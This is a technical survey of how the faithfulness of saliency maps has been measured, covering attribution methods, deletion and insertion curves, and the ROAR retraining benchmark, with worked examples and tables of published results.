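# Faithfulness metrics for saliency maps: what the benchmarks measured, why they disagreed, and what mechanistic interpretability can learn

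## Saliency maps and why they are hard to check

A saliency map is a picture, usually a heatmap, that marks the pixels a neural network relied on when it classified an image. For a photograph that a network labels "boat", the map might be bright over the hull and dark over the water. Researchers make similar maps for the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. The general term is attribution map, which is a list of scores, one per input feature, showing how much each feature mattered to one output of a model. Dozens of procedures, called attribution methods, produce these maps, and two methods applied to the same image and the same decision often give visibly different maps. From about 2015, researchers tried to determine which maps to trust by scoring them. Part of the difficulty they ran into appears even in a model simple enough to understand without a map.

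### From a linear model to a deep network

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a linear model, $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, in which two investments produce a total capital of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ after ten years. One reasonable attribution is the pair of weights, 1.05 and 10, which are the amounts that one more euro in each investment would add to the final capital. Another is the pair of products $w_ix_i$. If the investor put 100,000 euros into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the products are 105,000 and 10,000, which add up to the final capital. Both attributions are correct, although the second investment matters more by the weights and the first matters more by the products. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and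 Müller, 2017) makes the same distinction for images, between asking what makes an image more or less a car and asking what makes it a car.

In a linear model, each of the two questions has an exact answer that is easy to compute. A deep network has no fixed weight per pixel, which causes several problems.

A feature can saturate, meaning that increasing it further no longer changes the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU, the standard building block of image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a method based only on the slope gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ produced the whole output.

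Features also interact. With $f = x_1x_2$ and both inputs at 1, setting either one to zero reduces the output to zero, so each seems to deserve all the credit, and the credits add up to 2 for an output of 1. With $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, removing either input alone changes nothing, so each seems to deserve none. Such redundancy is common in photographs, where neighboring pixels carry much the same information. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with a constant value and trained a new network on the result. It still reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% on intact images. Since a random tenth of the pixels is enough for most of the original accuracy, it is doubtful that any one set of pixels is *the* important set.

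Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a map has as many unknown scores as features but only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps fit. Every attribution method adds assumptions to select a single map.

### The methods that recur

In what follows $f$ is the model's score for one class, $x$ is the input and $x_i$ is one of its features.

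In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) approximated the network near a given image with a linear model. The model's weights are the partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, and the gradient map shows their absolute values, taking the largest across the color channels. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network.

**Gradient times input** is $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, the counterpart of the products in the investment example. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) notes that a pixel with value zero always scores zero, so if zero encodes black, the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

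*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced **Guided Backprop**, which modifies how the gradient is computed at each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal if the unit was inactive on the forward pass, and Guided Backprop also blocks negative signals on the backward pass. The resulting maps are sharp, but they cannot show evidence against the class.

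**Integrated Gradients** averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the input:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the saturated example above, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half, and multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives $x$ its full credit of 1. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

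**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_j)}{\partial x_i}$$

Smilkov and colleagues noticed that the gradient changes sharply between images that a person cannot tell apart, and they treated those changes as noise to average away. **SmoothGrad-Squared** squares each gradient before averaging, while **VarGrad** takes the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies. Both lose the gradient's sign. The SmoothGrad-Squared score equals the variance plus the square of the mean gradient, so the two methods are closely related, but their results can differ completely. On a linear model the gradient never changes, so VarGrad gives every feature zero, while SmoothGrad-Squared still returns the squared gradient. The name "SmoothGrad" can be ambiguous because its public code squares the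 gradients by default, a step that, as Hooker and colleagues point out, the original paper does not describe.

**Grad-CAM** works on a late layer of the network, whose channels $A_k$ are coarse grids of activations. It weights each channel by the average of $\partial f/\partial A_k$ over the grid, sums the weighted channels and keeps the positive part. The result is a blurry map of regions. The method has no simple theoretical justification, as Bau notes in *Salience Maps* (2024), but people use it widely because it seems to work.

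**Occlusion** produces a saliency map without using gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a gray square across the image and recorded how far the class score dropped at each position. This takes hundreds of runs per image, and the map depends on the size of the square. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, only the larger squares produced a map centered on the main subject.

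**RISE** covers the image with many random masks and scores each pixel by the model's average confidence over the masks that leave it visible.

**SHAP** borrows the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, notes how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

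Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The exact sum is impractical to compute beyond about 20 features, so implementations approximate it.

On a linear model with a baseline of zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and one-feature-at-a-time occlusion all return $w_ix_i$. They differ only where the model is nonlinear, and there the scores depend on each method's assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this for $x_1x_2$ with both inputs at 1. Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly when the baseline is (0, 0) and gives all of it to $x_2$ when the baseline is (1, 0). Both results are correct for their baselines. SHAP with a zero baseline also gives one half to each input, but it does the same for $\max(x_1, x_2)$, so identical scores can come from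 a model that needs both inputs and a model that needs only one.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept conflating the two and that this could have serious consequences. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that is wrong about how the model reached that prediction.

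Montavon and colleagues describe the opposite combination, in which a map looks wrong but exposes a real flaw in the model. Two image classifiers were about equally accurate on horses. Maps for the first, a deep network, traced the outline of the animal. Maps for the second, a simpler model, highlighted a copyright tag that happened to appear on many of the horse photographs. These maps revealed that the second model was relying on the tag, but a reviewer who marked maps down for missing the horse would have rejected them.

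Usefulness is also a poor measure of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would know to believe the model when the highlights looked sensible, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

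They also wanted to stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. Users need a measurement of how faithful a method is, on which models and for which inputs.

### No answer key

Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody has a correct map to compare them with. Hooker and colleagues point out that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. An image classifier's predictions can be checked against photographs that people have labeled, but people have no way to label which pixels a network used.

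The lack of known correct maps makes it hard to check the metrics as well as the methods. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) observe in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that a true test of whether a metric measures faithfulness would require such maps. They tried to create some using images generated by known rules, but this limited them to very simple models, and the results did not resemble those they saw on more complex models.

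A strange saliency map is ambiguous when there is no known correct map to compare it with. In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients highlights the leaf on which a cabbage butterfly sits. The method may have failed, or the network may really use leaves to recognize this butterfly. Altering the image to find out introduces a third possible explanation, because the network may respond badly to a picture unlike any it trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish these explanations.

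### Judging by eye and by axiom

For several years, people mostly evaluated saliency maps by looking at them. Simonyan and colleagues printed theirs beside randomly chosen test images. They also turned the maps into object outlines and entered them in a 2013 object-finding contest, where they scored a 46.4% error against the winner's 29.9%. That was respectable for a network that had never trained on object locations. But the contest measured how well a map finds objects, which, as the copyright tag shows, is different from how well it shows what the model used. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images for two qualities: whether the highlights stayed on the object, and whether, in a picture of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" stayed on the monkey. SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They acknowledged that this was weak evidence,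 because the scattered pixels in a noisy map might be a faithful record of what the network does, in which case cleaning them up makes the map worse. A map's appearance also depended on the display settings, since a few extreme values could turn it almost entirely black unless the researchers capped them.

Sundararajan and colleagues took another route and wrote down axioms, properties that any good method should have. These are the main ones:

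- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- *Dummy*: a feature that the function ignores gets zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function get the same map.
- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- *Linearity*: the map of a weighted sum of two models is the weighted sum of their maps.
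- *Symmetry*: interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores.

Axioms are appealing because a proof holds for every dataset and architecture. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that enough axioms may rule out all but one method. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop both violate the sensitivity axiom. Among methods that integrate gradients along a single path from baseline to input, only Integrated Gradients, which uses a straight line, preserves symmetry. But if averaging over many paths is allowed, the Shapley value also qualifies, and the two methods can disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat subjective", and the axioms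 don't determine the baseline either.

A worse problem is that some axioms are easy to satisfy. Tomsett and colleagues point to a method that gives every pixel the same score. If each of $d$ pixels receives $(f(x) - f(x'))/d$, the scores add up correctly, depend only on the function, are linear in it, treat symmetric pixels alike, and give a lone changed pixel a nonzero score. Of the six axioms above, this map breaks only dummy, and an image network probably ignores very few pixels completely. Yet the map ranks no pixel above any other. Satisfying all six axioms doesn't guarantee a useful map either. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that Integrated Gradients, despite the axioms it satisfies, did poorly at identifying the pixels that contributed most, and concludes that the field needs benchmarks.

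Researchers have built four kinds of tests for whether a saliency map is faithful to the model. Removal tests delete the pixels the map ranks highest and track how quickly the model's confidence falls. Retraining tests, chiefly ROAR (Remove And Retrain), also delete those pixels from the training images, then measure how accurate a newly trained model is. Known-answer tests compare the map with something fixed in advance, such as a box a person drew around the object or a feature researchers planted in the data. Randomization tests scramble the model's weights or its training labels and check whether the map changes.

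## Removing the important pixels: deletion and insertion curves

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identify the reasoning behind removal metrics with Mill's method of difference, a nineteenth-century rule of scientific inference. Under this rule, if an effect occurs with a factor present and stops when that factor alone is absent, the factor is at least part of the cause. Covert et al. also count 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, that work by removing features.

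Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) made the best-known case for scoring maps this way in *RISE*. They argued that if a map has found the cause of a decision, removing that cause should force the model to change the decision. They imagine a network that labels a photograph "car" partly because of the road. Comparing the map with a box around the car would penalize the map for highlighting the road, but a removal metric would reward it because the model's confidence falls when the road is removed. The removal metric also needs no human labels, which saves work and keeps human ideas about what should matter out of the measurement. Jacovi and Goldberg later argued that any test of faithfulness must keep such ideas out.

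### Pixel flipping and AOPC

The first version of the test used handwritten digits. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP, an attribution method that passes the output score backward through the network and divides it at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it. To check LRP's maps, they flipped pixels. Nearly every pixel in these images is either black or white, coded as 1 and −1, so they could remove a pixel's information by multiplying it by −1. The network's confidence in the correct digit fell quickly when they flipped the highest-scored pixels first, and slowly when they flipped pixels with scores near zero.

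Bach and colleagues deliberately avoided comparing the maps with the outline of the digit. In a 3, the blank space on the left is important because ink there would make the digit an 8. LRP gave high scores to some of those blank pixels, and flipping them did turn threes into eights. A test that counted only inked pixels as important would have marked those scores as errors. They also foresaw a difficulty with photographs, where pixels can't be flipped and must be covered instead. A gray box hides a flower well enough, but it hardly hides a gray road or a koala's fur.

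Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs. They divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the patches with random noise, starting with the highest-ranked. This order is called most relevant first, or MoRF. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big) \right\rangle$$

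Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets denote the average over images. AOPC is the average drop in the model's output, and higher is better.

Samek and colleagues replaced 100 patches per image, or 15.7% of its area, in 5,040 images from each of three datasets. LRP scored best on all three. Deconvolution, a method related to Guided Backprop, came second, and the plain gradient came last. On one dataset the gradient did worse than a random order of patches. The metric thus exposed a weakness in a popular method, although Samek and colleagues point out that the gradient measures something else, namely which small changes would alter the score. All five researchers had also worked on LRP, but they argued that the test gave it no unfair advantage because the test assumes only that a good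 map ranks pixels by relevance.

Removing patches in the reverse order, least relevant first (LeRF), is a second test. If the ranking is good, the output should stay high until most of the image is gone. Samek and colleagues used the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves to compare ways of removing a patch.

### The deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the pair of scores that became standard. To compute the deletion score:

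1. Record the model's probability for the predicted class on the intact image.
2. Set the $N$ highest-ranked remaining pixels to zero.
3. Record the probability again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

A lower deletion score is better. To compute the insertion score:

1. Blur the image heavily and record the probability.
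2. Restore the $N$ highest-ranked remaining pixels to their original values.
3. Record the probability again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the original image is back.
5. Take the area under the curve of probability against the fraction restored.

A higher insertion score is better. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, describe a map for a photograph of an albatross with a deletion score of 0.27. They interpret this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the model stops recognizing the albatross. This is exact only if the predicted probability of "albatross" stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0, but it gives a rough sense of the scale.

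Deletion replaces missing pixels with a constant value, while insertion replaces them with a blurred version of the image. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur for insertion because an oval region of restored pixels on a plain canvas might look like a balloon, and the classifier might confidently label it as one. Blur avoids sharp edges around the restored region, and they noted that it raised the insertion scores of all methods. They chose a constant for deletion because they wanted the classifier's confidence to fall as fast as possible, and a good classifier can guess the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse detail that survives. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) still uses the same two fills in its definitions.

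Petsiuk and colleagues scored four methods on the ImageNet validation set, using the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. "Sliding window" is occlusion with a 64-by-64 square. LIME hides patches of the image at random and fits a linear model to the network's responses.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 (lower is better) | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 (higher is better) | Insertion, VGG16 |
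|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE had the best score in every column, but on VGG16 deletion it beat LIME by only 0.0034, and its own score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs. RISE also resembles the deletion test, since its random masks set pixels to zero too.

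Petsiuk and colleagues remark that the scores are better for ResNet50, as expected of the better classifier, but this is true only of insertion. All four methods have better deletion scores on VGG16, probably because VGG16 loses confidence more easily when part of an image is missing, which lowers both scores for any map, good or bad. Comparisons therefore make sense only between methods applied to the same model.

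### Why deletion and insertion can disagree

If deletion and insertion use the same fill value, the insertion curve is the least-relevant-first deletion curve read backwards, and the area under both is the same. After $k$ steps of insertion, the image contains the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and fill everywhere else. Deleting all the other pixels from the intact image, lowest-ranked first, gives the same image. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) derive this identity in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, where "deletion" already means least relevant first. They note that it fails in normal practice because deletion and insertion use different fills.

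Deletion first removes the top-ranked pixels from an otherwise complete image, so its early steps show whether the model's prediction depends on them. By the identity, insertion amounts to removing the lowest-ranked pixels first, which shows whether the prediction holds without them. A ranking can be good at the top and poor at the bottom, or the reverse.

A model with three features is enough to make the scores disagree. Let

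$$f = 0.6\cdot\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\cdot x_3$$

with all inputs equal to 1 and a fill value of 0. Removing one feature at a time gives four points on each curve, and the score is their mean.

| Ranking | Deletion curve | Deletion score | Insertion curve | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.55 | 0, 0.4, 1, 1 | 0.60 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1, 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.65 | 0, 0.6, 1, 1 | 0.65 |

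The ranking that starts with $x_3$ scores better on deletion, and the one that starts with $x_1$ scores better on insertion. Both scores describe the model correctly, but they differ because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are redundant. While $x_2$ is present, deleting $x_1$ changes nothing, so ranking $x_1$ first doesn't help the deletion score. When the input is empty, adding $x_1$ raises the output by 0.6 and adding $x_3$ by only 0.4, so ranking $x_1$ first gives a better insertion score.

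Hama and colleagues worked out the general rule. Switch the features one at a time from their starting values to their final values, and add up the outputs at all $n+1$ points. The total is

$$\sum_{u} (n - \lceil u \rceil + 1)\,\Delta_u$$

where $u$ runs over all sets of features and $\lceil u \rceil$ is the position in the ranking of the last member of $u$. For a single feature, $\Delta_u$ is the effect of switching it alone. For a larger set, it is the interaction: whatever the joint switch adds beyond the effects of the smaller sets inside it. (For the empty set, $\Delta_u$ is the starting output and $\lceil u \rceil$ is 0.) An interaction starts to count only when its last member switches. In the example, $x_1$ has an effect of 0.6 on insertion, with an interaction of −0.6 once $x_2$ arrives as well. On deletion $x_1$ has no effect of its own, and the whole loss of 0.6 comes when both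 are gone.

If a model has no interactions, deletion and insertion always agree about which of two rankings is better, because the two scores add up to the same constant for every ranking. In the example, that constant would be 1, the output on the full input plus the output on the empty input. The actual sums are 1.15 and 1.30, and the excess over 1 comes entirely from the redundancy. Neighboring pixels in photographs are also redundant, so the same conflict should be common in image models.

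The exact Shapley values here are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so SHAP ranks $x_3$ first and gets a worse insertion score than the ranking that starts with $x_1$. Hama and colleagues construct a similar case and conclude that neither the Shapley value nor the area under the curve is wrong, because they weight interactions differently. Sometimes no ranking is best at every step. In this example, the most damaging single deletion is $x_3$, which leaves 0.6, but the most damaging pair to delete is $x_1$ and $x_2$, which leaves 0.4, and a ranking that starts with $x_3$ cannot have $x_1$ and $x_2$ as its first two features.

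One compromise is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, using the same fill value for both. This is Samek and colleagues' area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, and *MambaLIFT* (2026) still uses it. The difference is 0.05 for the ranking that starts with $x_3$ and 0 for the one that starts with $x_1$. Hama and colleagues prove that a random ranking has an expected difference of zero, with or without interactions, so the $x_1$ ranking, which has the highest insertion score, is no better than chance by this measure.

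Real maps show the same tension between the two scores. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, computed both for their own method on 5,000 ImageNet images. Without smoothing, its maps scored 0.07 on deletion, the best of the methods compared, but a poor 0.54 on insertion. Blurring the maps worsened the deletion score to 0.12 and improved the insertion score to 0.63. Blurring gathers the top-ranked pixels into solid regions. This probably worsens deletion because one compact gap disrupts a classifier less than scattered gaps of the same total size, and improves insertion because one compact piece of the object is easier to classify than scattered pixels on a blurred image.

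### Choices that move the score

Removal metrics leave several details to whoever computes them, such as what to replace pixels with. Tomsett and colleagues found that researchers had replaced pixels in different ways, mostly without explaining why. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* argues that this freedom can be abused, and shows that innocent-looking changes to the settings can greatly alter the results across several datasets, models and explanation methods. It proposes ranking explanation methods over many settings instead of one.

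Deletion and insertion curves can track either the class probability or the logit, which is the raw class score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Petsiuk and colleagues measured the probability, whereas Samek and colleagues used the logit when they compared fills. When the probability is near 1, it hardly responds to lost evidence. In a two-class model, a fall in the logit from 8 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.98. Hama and colleagues show that for a logistic regression the best possible ranking is the same on both scales, but the scales can still disagree about which of two imperfect rankings is better. Suppose a logistic model has a logit of 5, and removing features 1, 2 and 3 lowers it by 5, 3 and 0.5 respectively. Removing them in the order 1, 3, 2 gives a mean logit of 0.25 and a mean probability of 0.48, while the order 2, 1, 3 gives 0.125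 and 0.49. A lower mean is better for deletion, so the second order scores better on the logit but worse on the probability.

Deletion scores depend on the step size and stopping point. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) averages the model's output over only ten images, from intact to fully covered. The intact image supplies a tenth of that average, so if the model starts out fully confident, no map can score below 0.1. RISE's score on ResNet50 was 0.108. The choice between taking a plain mean and joining the points with straight lines matters less, because it changes the scores but never the order of the methods.

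Where the test stops can change how saliency methods rank. Samek and colleagues computed AOPC over only the top 15.7% of the pixel ranking, while the deletion score continues until every pixel is removed. In an experiment from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Integrated Gradients produced by far the steepest initial drop and then leveled off, so stopping early would favor it. The review links that initial drop to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a network.

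**Patch size.** Removing whole patches makes such accidents less likely, but it requires an assumption about how large the meaningful parts of an image are. Tomsett and colleagues removed single pixels to avoid that assumption. But their images were 32 by 32 pixels, so one pixel covered 0.1% of the area, not much less than the 0.16% that a 9-by-9 patch covers in a standard ImageNet picture. Single pixels are a much finer unit on large images, where *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) finds that a falling curve reflects both the loss of information and the disturbance that isolated altered pixels cause.

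The choice of fill value seems to matter most. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, removed patches in random order, without any attribution method, and measured how much the area under the curve depended on the setup. The typical variation (interquartile range) was 0.188 for the fill value, 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the patch shape. For comparison, RISE beat Grad-CAM by 0.016 on the deletion metric with ResNet50.

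The choice of fill can change the ranking of the methods as well as their scores. Blücher and colleagues compared three methods by removing the most important patches first. Integrated Gradients ranked first when they filled the gaps with pieces of other training images, but last when they used a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

Even a simple fill is easy to misdescribe. "Zero" means black for raw pixel values, but the dataset's average color if the inputs are standardized first, as they often are. Filling with black doesn't change pixels that were already black. "Mean color" may refer to the mean of the dataset, the image or the patch. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) shows that filling each patch with its own mean hides less from the model than using one solid color, especially when the patches are small. Samek and colleagues compared four fills on one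 dataset and found that blur removed almost no information, while a constant average color lowered the score only gradually. Two kinds of random noise separated important from unimportant patches much more clearly.

The right fill also depends on the model. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet50 networks, a standard one and one trained on heavily altered images. When flat patches covered much of the picture, the second network stayed confident in the correct class, but the standard one did not. The standard network had learned from intact photographs, so some of its lost confidence may have come from the unfamiliar patches rather than from losing what they covered.

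## Retraining after removal: the ROAR benchmark

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on, such as intact photographs, and the inputs it is tested on, such as photographs covered in patches. A deletion curve cannot separate the effect of this shift from the effect of lost evidence. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* cites an experiment in which random scores did about as well as real attribution methods when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. That would make sense if damage to the images, rather than the lost evidence, caused much of the drop.

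ROAR (Remove And Retrain) tries to separate the two effects. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, reason that a fill value counts as uninformative only under two conditions: it has no relation to the correct label, and the network has had the chance to learn this. A constant gray meets the first condition from the start. It meets the second only if the network trains on images that contain it, so they train a new network on the damaged images:

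1. Train a network on the intact images.
2. Compute an attribution map for every image, in the training set and the test set alike, and rank the pixels.
3. In every image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the dataset's average color.
4. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the modified training images, and measure its accuracy on the modified test images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, with several training runs each.
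6. Do the same with a random ranking, for comparison.

The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the ranking. Because the network has trained on images with gray patches, low accuracy means the images have lost information needed to classify them, not merely that the patches are unfamiliar.

Hooker and colleagues first tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried information about the label. Because they knew the correct ranking, they could compare it with a random one and with the worst possible one, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. With retraining, removing features in the worst order doesn't reduce accuracy until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, are gone. Without retraining, accuracy falls much earlier, so even the worst ranking appears to put informative features first.

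### The 2019 results

The main experiment used three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). Hooker and colleagues tested 18 estimators, their term for ways of ranking pixels. Most were variants of the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. Two controls, a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which detects edges, did not use the model. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of the 540 modified datasets, for a total of 2,700.

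Random removal already showed how much distribution shift matters. When a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image were replaced, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, not far above guessing among 1,000 classes. A network retrained on the modified images reached 63.53%, so retraining recovered more than four fifths of the lost accuracy. In the 2018 experiments, a retrained network still reached 45.40% with 99% of the pixels replaced.

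The next table gives ImageNet accuracy for networks trained on only a tenth of each image's pixels. The middle column is for networks trained on the lowest-ranked tenth, which is left after the top-ranked 90% is removed, and the right-hand column is for networks trained on the top-ranked tenth.

| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
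| Sobel edge filter | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, gradient | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Integrated Gradients | 29.41% | 67.55% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Guided Backprop | 15.53% | 62.42% |
| VarGrad, gradient | 10.41% | 53.38% |
| VarGrad, Integrated Gradients | 25.25% | 67.17% |
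| VarGrad, Guided Backprop | 14.93% | 62.09% |

The three base methods did worse than random removal, and worse than an edge filter that doesn't use the network. The same was true on Birdsnap and Food-101. On Birdsnap, removing the top 90% of pixels left accuracy between 56% and 60% for the base methods, compared with 38% for random removal. The only exception was Guided Backprop, which slightly beat random removal on all three datasets when only 10% of pixels were removed. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than all the other methods.

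The base methods failed partly because of how they ranked pixels. A gradient can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and a plain ranking puts the strongly negative pixels last, so they remain after the top 90% is removed. These pixels probably lie on the object as often as the strongly positive ones do. This would explain why each base method has nearly the same accuracy in both columns, since the most positive and most negative tenths of the pixels would be about equally informative. The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues avoids the problem by using absolute values.

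The 2018 experiments support this reading. Squaring the scores gives the same ranking as taking their absolute values, and it lowered the gradient's accuracy at 90% removal from 67.76% to 62.31%, compared with 63.70% for random removal. Ranking by size alone therefore made the gradient slightly better than random instead of worse. Averaging over noisy copies without squaring made it worse, at 70.29%. Accuracy fell to 10.79% only when squaring and averaging were combined, and Hooker and colleagues left the reason unexplained.

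### Keeping pixels instead of removing them

The right-hand column comes from a variant called keep-and-retrain (KAR), which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. Hooker and colleagues considered it a weak benchmark because it hardly separated the methods. In the 2018 experiments, the gap between the best and worst methods never exceeded about 7 points under KAR but reached nearly 60 under ROAR. They concluded that finding pixels worth keeping is easier than finding pixels whose removal does the most harm.

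The larger experiment supports this less clearly. On Birdsnap, keeping the top tenth of pixels gave 65.36% accuracy with SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, 47.76% with VarGrad applied to Guided Backprop, and 37.24% with random pixels. KAR does separate the methods there, but it favors different ones than ROAR does. On ImageNet, too, Guided Backprop has the best result at keeping and the worst at removing. VarGrad applied to the gradient is the best at removing and ten points worse than random at keeping, although it beats random when 30% of the pixels stay.

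The two tests can conflict without either being broken, since deletion and insertion scores can also disagree about a map when features are redundant. But the gap between the columns for the squared and variance-based methods is wide enough to need an explanation. Removing the pixels these methods select greatly reduces accuracy, but keeping only those pixels is often no more useful than keeping a random tenth of the image.

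### A different model, redundant features and the cost

Reviewers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, disagreed about the paper by Hooker and colleagues. The chair who accepted it described the discussion as extensive and controversial, and asked for significant changes to the text.

One reviewer asked Hooker and colleagues what ROAR measures, since a saliency map is supposed to explain an existing network and ROAR tests newly trained ones. The reviewer gave the example of a digit classifier that uses only decoy pixels added to the corner of each image. A faithful map highlights the corner. But when ROAR removes the corner and trains a new network, that network can learn to use the digit instead, so accuracy barely falls and the faithful map scores badly. A map that also highlighted the digit would score better, even though the original network didn't use the digit.

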